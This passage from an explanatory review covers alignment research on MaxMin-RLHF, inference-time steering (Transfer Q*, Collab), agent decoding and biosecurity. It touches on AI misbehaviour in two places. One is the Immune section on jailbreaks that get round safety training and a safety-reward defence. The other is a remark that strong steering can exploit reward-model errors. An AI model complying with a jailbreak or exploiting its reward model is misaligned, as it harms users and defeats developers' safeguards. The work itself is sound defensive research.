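The rule also has a practical benefit when a company's users differ from its raters. Chakraborty and colleagues show that maximizing the lowest group's reward is equivalent to preparing for the worst possible mix of groups. A policy trained this way therefore has a guaranteed minimum reward for any split, even if the raters split 80/20 and the users split 30/70.

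### What the experiments found

The first test used GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to write film reviews. In the simulated preference data, 80% of the comparisons favoured positive reviews and 20% favoured short ones. Ordinary RLHF produced very positive but long reviews, while MaxMin-RLHF produced reviews that were both positive and short. This is a fairly easy case because a review can be both, so it provides little evidence about how the method handles groups whose wishes conflict.

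The second test used a larger model, Tulu2-7B, and GPT-4 simulated groups of raters with opposite tastes. In the P1 dataset, one group wanted answers an elementary school student could easily understand, and the other wanted answers only a PhD student in the field could follow.

Chakraborty and colleagues first measured how accurately a single reward model predicted each group's choices as the majority grew:

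| Majority to minority | Accuracy for majority | Accuracy for minority |
|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% |
| 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% |
| 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% |
| 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% |

At a 10:1 ratio of majority to minority, the model predicted the minority's choices less accurately than chance. Most of the drop in accuracy had already occurred at 2:1, which suggests that a minority doesn't have to be tiny to lose its influence.

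They then compared the trained policies by win rate, the share of head-to-head comparisons each policy won. On P1, MaxMin-RLHF had a win rate of 57.5% for the majority and 60.0% for the minority, compared with 55.1% and 45.1% for training on a single reward at 10:1. The test used only 50 prompts, so each win rate has a sampling error of about seven points. The majority's difference of 2.4 points is well within that error. The minority's difference of 14.9 points is more promising, but it is only about one and a half times the sampling error of a difference between two win rates.

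In an early abstract, Chakraborty and colleagues reported that the method improved win rates for minority groups by "over 33%" without compromising the majority. The figure seems to refer to the rise from 45.1% to 60.0%, which is a 33% relative increase. They left it out of the abstract published at ICML.

Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, repeated the film-review test with different group proportions. In their tests, MaxMin-RLHF needed a minority of about 20%, the share used in the original test, to bring the two groups close to parity. Each reward model learns only from its own group's data, so with 10,000 comparisons a 1% minority supplies 100, and the error in its reward is roughly ten times what it would be with all the data.

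Their alternative uses everyone's comparisons to learn features that the groups have in common. In a version of the film-review task where both groups valued brevity, it raised the minority's score from 0.590 to 0.687 when the minority was 1% of the data. Training on the true rewards gave a score of 0.808. On school mathematics problems with a 5% minority, their method scored 0.288 and MaxMin scored 0.137, but MaxMin scored higher with minorities of 15% and 20%. MaxMin also scored higher with a 1% minority than with 5%, so some of these differences may be luck.

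Both teams simulated their raters. GPT-4 instructed to prefer simple answers is probably more consistent than a person, and real groups are unlikely to separate as cleanly as the simulated ones.

### Who counts as worst off?

The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards, so people's choices don't determine the level of either. This is harmless with one reward model, but MaxMin-RLHF compares reward levels between groups.

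In the 80/20 example without the KL penalty, three versions of the rewards predict exactly the same choices but lead to different best policies for the worst-off group. If each group's rewards are centred on zero, the majority gives A 1.1 and B −1.1, the minority does the reverse, and the best policy is an even mix of A and B. If both groups' reward for B is zero, the majority gives A 2.2, the minority gives A −2.2, and the best policy is always to write B. If both groups' reward for A is zero instead, the best policy is always to write A.

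This problem doesn't arise for the grid robot because "no delivery" is a natural zero. Answers to a question have no such baseline, and neither of the paper's published algorithms sets one. So which group MaxMin-RLHF protects could depend on arbitrary details of how the reward models were trained.

Chidambaram and colleagues offer a good fix. They minimize the largest regret, which is the reward a group loses compared with its own ideal policy:

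$$R_u(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_u^*}[r_u] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r_u]$$

Any constant added to $r_u$ cancels. In the example, the answer is an even mix wherever the zeros are.

Regret still depends on the scale of the rewards. If the minority preferred B with probability 0.99 instead of 0.9, its reward gap would double to 4.6, and minimizing the largest regret would mean writing A only 32% of the time. Consistent choices count as strong feelings in the formula, but the minority may just be more careful raters. Economists sometimes rescale everyone's utilities to the same range so that no one can dominate by reporting extreme values. *Justifications of Welfare Guarantees under Normalized Utilities* (2019) discusses this argument for rescaling and the older objection that there is no sound way to compare utilities between people.

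### Small groups, extreme groups and noise

Someone also has to choose the number of groups. If there are too few, each group's reward model averages over people who disagree, which is the original problem on a smaller scale, and if there are too many, each model has too little data. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) argues that groups may be unstable, too fine or too coarse. Its method skips the grouping step and fits a set of reward models whose votes match the population's, so in the example, 74% of the votes would go to A.

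The choice matters a lot under MaxMin, because a group's size doesn't appear in the objective. A group with 1% of the raters counts as much as one with 80%. This is intended when the 1% are people whom developers usually neglect, but it also means that a few people with extreme tastes could steer the whole model if the algorithm gave them their own group. One of the simulated groups in the MaxMin paper wanted unfriendly answers, and there is no reason under the egalitarian rule to ignore that group.

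*Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) argues for a floor of non-negotiable objectives, and accepts that this would rule out many preferences people have. A floor would deal with the worst cases, but somebody would have to choose the objectives, and people whose preferences it rules out are likely to object.

Indifferent raters cause a less obvious problem. Suppose one group can't tell A and B apart, so its reward model gives both a score of 0, while everyone else prefers A and has rewards centred on zero. Once the policy starts to favour A, the indifferent group becomes the worst off. No update can raise its score, so the KL penalty pulls the policy back to the reference model, and the others gain nothing. Under minimum regret, the indifferent group never loses anything, so it doesn't stop the policy from improving for everyone else.

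Real data probably contains many such raters. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, studied two RLHF datasets and found that removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's judgement of harm for 18.6% of prompts. They argue that researchers should check whether answers reflect real preferences before deciding how to combine them. Checking first matters even more for MaxMin, because a group whose answers are just noise could decide the outcome.

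### Alternatives to protecting the worst-off group

*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* takes the opposing view that a single policy should maximize the average reward across types of user. Several newer papers treat the average and the minimum as two ends of a scale. A common way to write it is

$$\left( \sum_u w_u\, U_u^{\,\rho} \right)^{1/\rho}$$

where $U_u$ is group $u$'s utility and $w_u$ its weight. Suppose each group's favourite answer is worth 1 and the other 0, and the weights are 0.8 and 0.2. At $\rho = 1$ the formula gives the average, and the best policy always writes A. As $\rho$ approaches 0, the best policy writes A 80% of the time. As $\rho$ falls towards minus infinity, only the worst-off group matters and the answer is an even mix.

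*Projection Optimization* (2025) treats MaxMin-RLHF as the limiting case of a similar family. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) uses another such family to decide whose feedback to collect on a limited budget, and proves that the weights stop mattering near the MaxMin end. The middle setting, where each group gets its way in proportion to its size, resembles the aim of *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025). This setting seems a reasonable default for matters of taste, since a small group gets some of what it wants but can't veto what everyone else wants.

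*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) tries to give every group a result comparable to its own best option. Its groups can overlap, whereas MaxMin-RLHF puts each rater in exactly one. Overlap is an advantage because the same person can be elderly, rural and a nurse.

None of these proposals has become standard. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, credits MaxMin-RLHF with making the rule for combining preferences more explicit, but doesn't treat all of this research as settled practice. Making the rule explicit is useful in itself, because ordinary RLHF also has a rule for whose preferences win, and developers can apply it without noticing they have chosen one.

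Personalization avoids the trade-off by giving each group its own policy, so every group's gap can be zero. Halpern and colleagues describe methods that estimate an individual's reward from a handful of choices by assuming that people's tastes are combinations of a few common ones. They also warn that personalized answers may narrow what people read and reinforce what they already believe. Personalization can't help when many people have to share one output, such as a town's flood warning or the summary of a public report.

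## Steering a model while it generates, 2024–2026

Training a separate policy for every group is expensive. **Inference-time alignment** avoids this training by steering a model as it writes. In his thesis outline, Chakraborty presents it as a low-cost way to personalize a model in real time. A company could serve everyone with one model and change the reward for each user, but it would still have to learn what each user wants.

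*Transfer Q* (NeurIPS 2024) gives two further reasons. Fine-tuning a large model means updating billions of parameters, which takes a lot of computing power. Many companies also keep their models' parameters private, so outsiders can't fine-tune them at all. Chakraborty shared first authorship of the paper with Soumya Suvra Ghosal, also at Maryland.

### Scoring the next token

A reward model scores finished answers, whereas a language model picks one token at a time. To steer it, developers need to know how good the final answer is likely to be if the model picks a particular token now. The **Q-function** gives the expected final reward after a given next step, if a given policy then writes the rest:

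$$Q^{\pi}(s,z) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi(\cdot \mid s,z)}\left[r(s,z,\tau)\right]$$

Here $s$ is the prompt plus the text so far, $z$ is the candidate token, and $\tau$ is the rest of the answer, generated by policy $\pi$. The ideal score, $Q^*$, is the value under the best possible policy. But computing it requires a model that already follows that policy, and such a model wouldn't need steering.

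Controlled decoding, an earlier method by Sidharth Mudgal and colleagues, lets the unaligned reference model finish the answer instead. This can undervalue a good start. In the wine stain example, suppose the next token is either "Historically" or "Blot". A good model would follow "Blot" with a short list of steps worth 2, but the reference model would go off topic and produce an answer worth only 0.5. If "Historically" leads to an answer worth 1 with either model, controlled decoding favours it, even though "Blot" could lead to a better answer.

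Transfer Q* gives the job of finishing the answer to a helper, a model that somebody has already aligned. Many such models are free to download. For each new token, the method works as follows:

1. Take ten candidate tokens from the helper.
2. Have the helper finish the answer from each candidate.
3. Score each finished answer with the reward model.
4. Reweight the candidates by their scores and choose one.
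5. Add that token to the text, discard the completions, and start again.

The reweighting has the same form as the best policy under a KL penalty:

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(z \mid s) = \frac{1}{C}\; \pi_{\text{helper}}(z \mid s)\; e^{Q(s,z)/\alpha}$$

$Q$ is the score from step 3, $C$ makes the probabilities add up to one, and $\alpha$ controls how closely the result follows the helper. If the helper gives "Historically" a probability of 0.7 and "Blot" 0.3, and their scores are 1 and 2, the new probabilities are 0.46 and 0.54 at $\alpha = 1$, and 0.24 and 0.76 at $\alpha = 0.5$. With the reference model's scores of 1 and 0.5, "Blot" would have fallen to 0.21 at $\alpha = 1$.

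The formula counts the reward twice if the helper was already trained on it. Under a KL penalty of weight $\beta$, the helper's probabilities already contain a factor of $e^{r/\beta}$, and steering adds another. For a one-token answer with $\alpha = \beta = 1$, this is identical to training the helper with a penalty weight of 0.5. Some of the benefit may therefore come from optimizing the same reward more strongly, which developers could also do by training with a smaller penalty.

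Chakraborty and colleagues prove that the average reward falls short of the best possible by at most

$$\beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\rho^* \,\|\, \rho_{\text{ref}}) - \alpha h$$

where $\rho^*$ always writes the best answer, $\rho_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, and $h$, which is never negative, measures how far the steering moves the helper's choices. The first term limits the shortfall of the helper on its own. The second is the improvement from steering, so in theory steering never lowers the helper's average reward.

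However, the first term can be very large for long answers. If the best answer has 100 tokens and the reference model gives each a 50% chance, the divergence is about 69. With $\beta = 0.1$, the limit is 6.9, which rules nothing out if rewards lie between 0 and 1.

The proof also assumes exact averages over completions, but the published algorithm scores only one completion per candidate token. A token can therefore be chosen because its one completion happened to score well, even though the algorithm then discards that completion and the helper may never write it again.

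### A helper aligned to a different reward

Often nobody has aligned a helper to the reward a user wants. Suppose developers trained the helper to be polite, but the user wants brevity. Transfer Q* can still use its completions by giving each one a weight:

$$w(\tau) \propto \exp\left(\frac{r_{\text{target}}(\tau) - r_{\text{helper}}(\tau)}{\beta}\right)$$

For example, the helper might be equally likely to write a curt ending, scoring 2 for brevity and 1 for politeness, or a courteous one, scoring 1 for brevity and 2 for politeness. The unweighted average brevity score is 1.5. With $\beta = 1$, the curt ending gets 88% of the weight and the average rises to 1.88, the same as for a model aligned to brevity.

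The method recovers the politeness reward, up to a constant, by comparing the helper's probabilities with the reference model's, so it doesn't need access to the reward. This uses the same identity as SAIL, which is exact only if the helper is the best policy for its reward, and no real training run achieves that. The weights also need a normalizing constant that sums over every possible completion, which nobody can compute for real text. And reweighting can't produce short answers if the helper never writes them.

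Chakraborty and colleagues tested this version by altering reward models artificially and by switching to different ones. It earned the highest average reward in both kinds of test. In the artificial tests, treating the helper's reward as if it were already the right one did worse, which suggests that the correction helps.

### How well Transfer Q* works, and what it costs

The main tests used six combinations of data and models, with language models of about seven billion parameters. Transfer Q*'s average reward was up to 1.45 times that of controlled decoding. The plots scale rewards so that the reference model is at 0 and Transfer Q* is at 1. If the ratio comes from those scaled numbers, it means Transfer Q*'s gain over the reference model was up to 45% larger than controlled decoding's, which is a smaller claim than saying its answers were 45% better.

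The same reward model also steers the text, so a high average reward partly shows that steering raises the reward it targets. GPT-4's ratings of answers to 300 prompts, on a scale from 1 to 10, are a better check. The table shows how often Transfer Q* won or tied on these ratings. ARGS is an earlier method that uses a reward model to adjust each token's probability.

| Compared with | UltraFeedback | HH-RLHF | Berkeley Nectar |
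|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled decoding | 66.67% | 65.34% | 67.34% |
| The helper alone | 70.67% | 77.34% | 70.00% |
| ARGS using the helper | 68.00% | 71.33% | 74.00% |

These rates look stronger than they are because they count ties in Transfer Q*'s favour. If GPT-4 gave equal scores on 35% of prompts, two equally good methods would each have a win-tie rate of 67.5%. Without knowing the number of ties, readers can't tell whether the 67.34% against controlled decoding reflects a clear lead or none. The comparison also used an approximate version of controlled decoding, without the extra module that the original method trains, because the original code wasn't available.

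A high reward doesn't guarantee a correct answer. In one of the paper's sample answers, Transfer Q* has to find the next number after 2, 6, 14, 30 and 62, and it wrongly describes each term as three times the last. Each term is actually twice the last plus 2, so the next number is 126.

The larger problem is the amount of computation. For a 100-token answer, generating ten completions at every step takes about 49,500 extra tokens and 1,000 reward scores, while ordinary generation takes 100 tokens. Much of this work can run in parallel, so the delay needn't be 500 times as long, but the total computation stays the same. Because Transfer Q* needs little setup but a lot of computation for each answer, it makes most sense for rewards that change often or that few people use. For a popular product, it would probably be better to train the model once.

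The same budget would be enough to generate almost 500 complete answers and keep the one the reward model scores highest. This simple method, best-of-N sampling, is hard to beat. Chakraborty and colleagues use it as their "oracle", the standard that other methods try to reach, and report only that Transfer Q* narrows the gap with it.

Other researchers have since worked on reducing the computation that reward-guided generation requires. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) reports that FaRMA, a 2025 method, needs fewer calls to the reward model and substantially less computation. Steering by reward therefore does not inherently require so much computation.

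Strong steering, like training, can exploit errors in the reward model. *MIRA*, a 2025 paper led by Kevin Zhai and co-authored by Chakraborty, is about reducing this problem in image generators. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs*, another 2025 paper, led by Mohamad Fares El Hajj Chehade, is about satisficing, or settling for good enough instead of the maximum.

### Collab: switching between models

Transfer Q* relies on one aligned model, while *Collab*, which Chakraborty led, switches among several within an answer. For every token, each model proposes candidate tokens and completes the answer from each one. A candidate's score is its expected reward minus a penalty for how much that model's probabilities differ from the reference model's. The method adds the highest-scoring candidate to the text, and all the models continue from there.

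The penalty is the same for every token a model proposes at that step. If one model's best candidate has an expected reward of 2.0 and a penalty of 0.5, and another's has 1.8 and 0.1, the second model supplies the token.

Chakraborty and colleagues report that Collab earned up to 1.56 times the average reward of the best existing decoding method. Their baselines included each model steered on its own with Transfer Q*, and best-of-N sampling from the same models. With GPT-4 as judge, Collab won or tied on between 50.00% and 73.75% of prompts across seven set-ups. The lowest rate was against best-of-N sampling. Collab lost on half of those prompts, and the other half includes any ties, so it won no more often than it lost.

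Switching between two similar models performed poorly, while adding more diverse ones raised the reward. This fits the idea behind the method, because a second model is useful only if it sometimes proposes something better. But the tests didn't include the paper's most appealing case, a chat model working with a chemistry expert. Each pair consisted of general-purpose chat models from the same family, which makes it much easier to switch in the middle of a sentence.

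Collab's theoretical guarantee has a more basic weakness. It depends on the largest difference between the target reward and the reward each model learned, but the team acknowledges that the models' rewards are hidden. Even if they were known, adding 10 to all of one model's rewards would change the guarantee without changing the model.

### Immune: steering away from harmful answers

Ghosal led the next paper in the series, *Immune* (Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025), published at the computer vision conference CVPR. It applied steering to models that accept images as well as text. Safety training can fail against a jailbreak, a prompt or image that gets round it. Immune adds a safety reward during generation, so the defence no longer depends only on training.

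Suppose a jailbroken model is 90% likely to begin its reply with "Sure" and 10% likely to begin with "Sorry". If the likely answers have safety scores of −2 after "Sure" and 1 after "Sorry", the reweighting formula raises the probability of "Sorry" to 69% with $\alpha = 1$ and to 98% with $\alpha = 0.5$. The same calculation applies at later tokens, so the method can still steer the reply toward safety after a bad start.

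Ghosal and colleagues found that Immune reduced the success rate of text-based jailbreaks on LLaVA-1.6, an open model, by 57.82% compared with the unprotected model and by 16.78% compared with the best earlier defence. The second figure is a better measure of the method's value, since a developer choosing a defence would compare Immune with the alternatives.

The protection is only as good as the safety reward. It also works only while the developer controls how the model generates text, because someone who downloads an open model can leave the safety step out. Chakraborty has also co-written several papers on attacks against AI systems, according to his dblp page.

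### Agents and longer reasoning

Transfer Q* and Collab need a model's probabilities for each next token, which many commercial services don't provide. The argument from closed models therefore supports these two methods less well than it first seems to. Chakraborty and his Google co-authors recognized this in *Review, Refine, Repeat*, which he led. Their method, Iterative Agent Decoding (IAD), only requires sending prompts and reading replies.

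IAD is for agents, systems in which a language model carries out a task such as writing code or searching a shop's website. The model makes a first attempt, and a verifier scores it. The next prompt includes the best and worst attempts so far, with instructions to improve on the best and avoid the mistakes of the worst. After several rounds, the method returns the highest-scoring attempt.

In one test, Google's Gemini-1.5-Flash had to turn rough sketches into web pages. A single attempt had a layout score of 17.9. More attempts helped both IAD and best-of-N:

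| Attempts | Best-of-N | IAD |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 21.45 | 24.78 |
| 4 | 24.02 | 25.97 |
| 6 | 25.75 | 26.75 |

IAD's lead shrank from 3.3 points to 1.0. IAD must also make its attempts one after another, while best-of-N can make them all at once. IAD is therefore most attractive when each attempt takes a lot of compute and a user can wait.

Chakraborty and colleagues removed most of the randomness from the model's output to check whether the feedback itself was helping. Best-of-N stopped improving at about 21.9, while IAD still reached about 26. This is good evidence that the model used the feedback, but the comparison is unfair to best-of-N, which depends on varied attempts.

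The verifier in the sketch test was unusually good because it compared each attempt with the correct web page, which a real user wouldn't have. IAD's advantage shrank when the team made the scores noisier or less detailed, so the verifier's quality probably matters more in practice than the choice between these two methods.

Ghosal also led *Does Thinking More Always Help?* (2025), which Chakraborty co-wrote. It examines whether reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, give better answers when made to reason for longer. The alternative is to use the same amount of computation on several shorter attempts and take the majority answer. If a model answers a yes-or-no question correctly 60% of the time, the majority of five independent attempts is right 68% of the time. If its accuracy is 40%, voting lowers it to 32%.

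Other researchers have also applied token-level steering to reasoning. *TARo* (2026) uses a reward model trained on step-by-step mathematics and a router that learns how strongly to apply it at each token, whereas Transfer Q* uses one fixed setting throughout. TARo improved reasoning by up to 22.4% over the unsteered model and up to 8.4% over earlier token-level methods. This supports the general approach, but the extra components need training, which removes some of the approach's original appeal.

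Chakraborty's thesis outline from April 2026 also ends with reasoning models. His dblp page lists no papers from 2026, but it was last updated on 9 January.

### The biosecurity roadmap

In October 2025, Chakraborty co-wrote *Generative AI for Biosciences*, a paper on the misuse of generative AI in biology whose subtitle includes the phrase "Roadmap to Biosecurity". Zaixi Zhang led the paper, and Chakraborty is listed second among its 18 authors, who include the geneticist George Church and Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety.

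His work on steering is relevant to part of this problem. A company that hosts a biology model could use a safety reward to steer it away from dangerous designs, if the reward model can recognize them. Dangerous designs are harder to recognize than abusive replies, because knowledge of a toxin can also help someone make an antidote. A model that anyone can download also needs safeguards outside the model, such as checks by the companies that make DNA to order.
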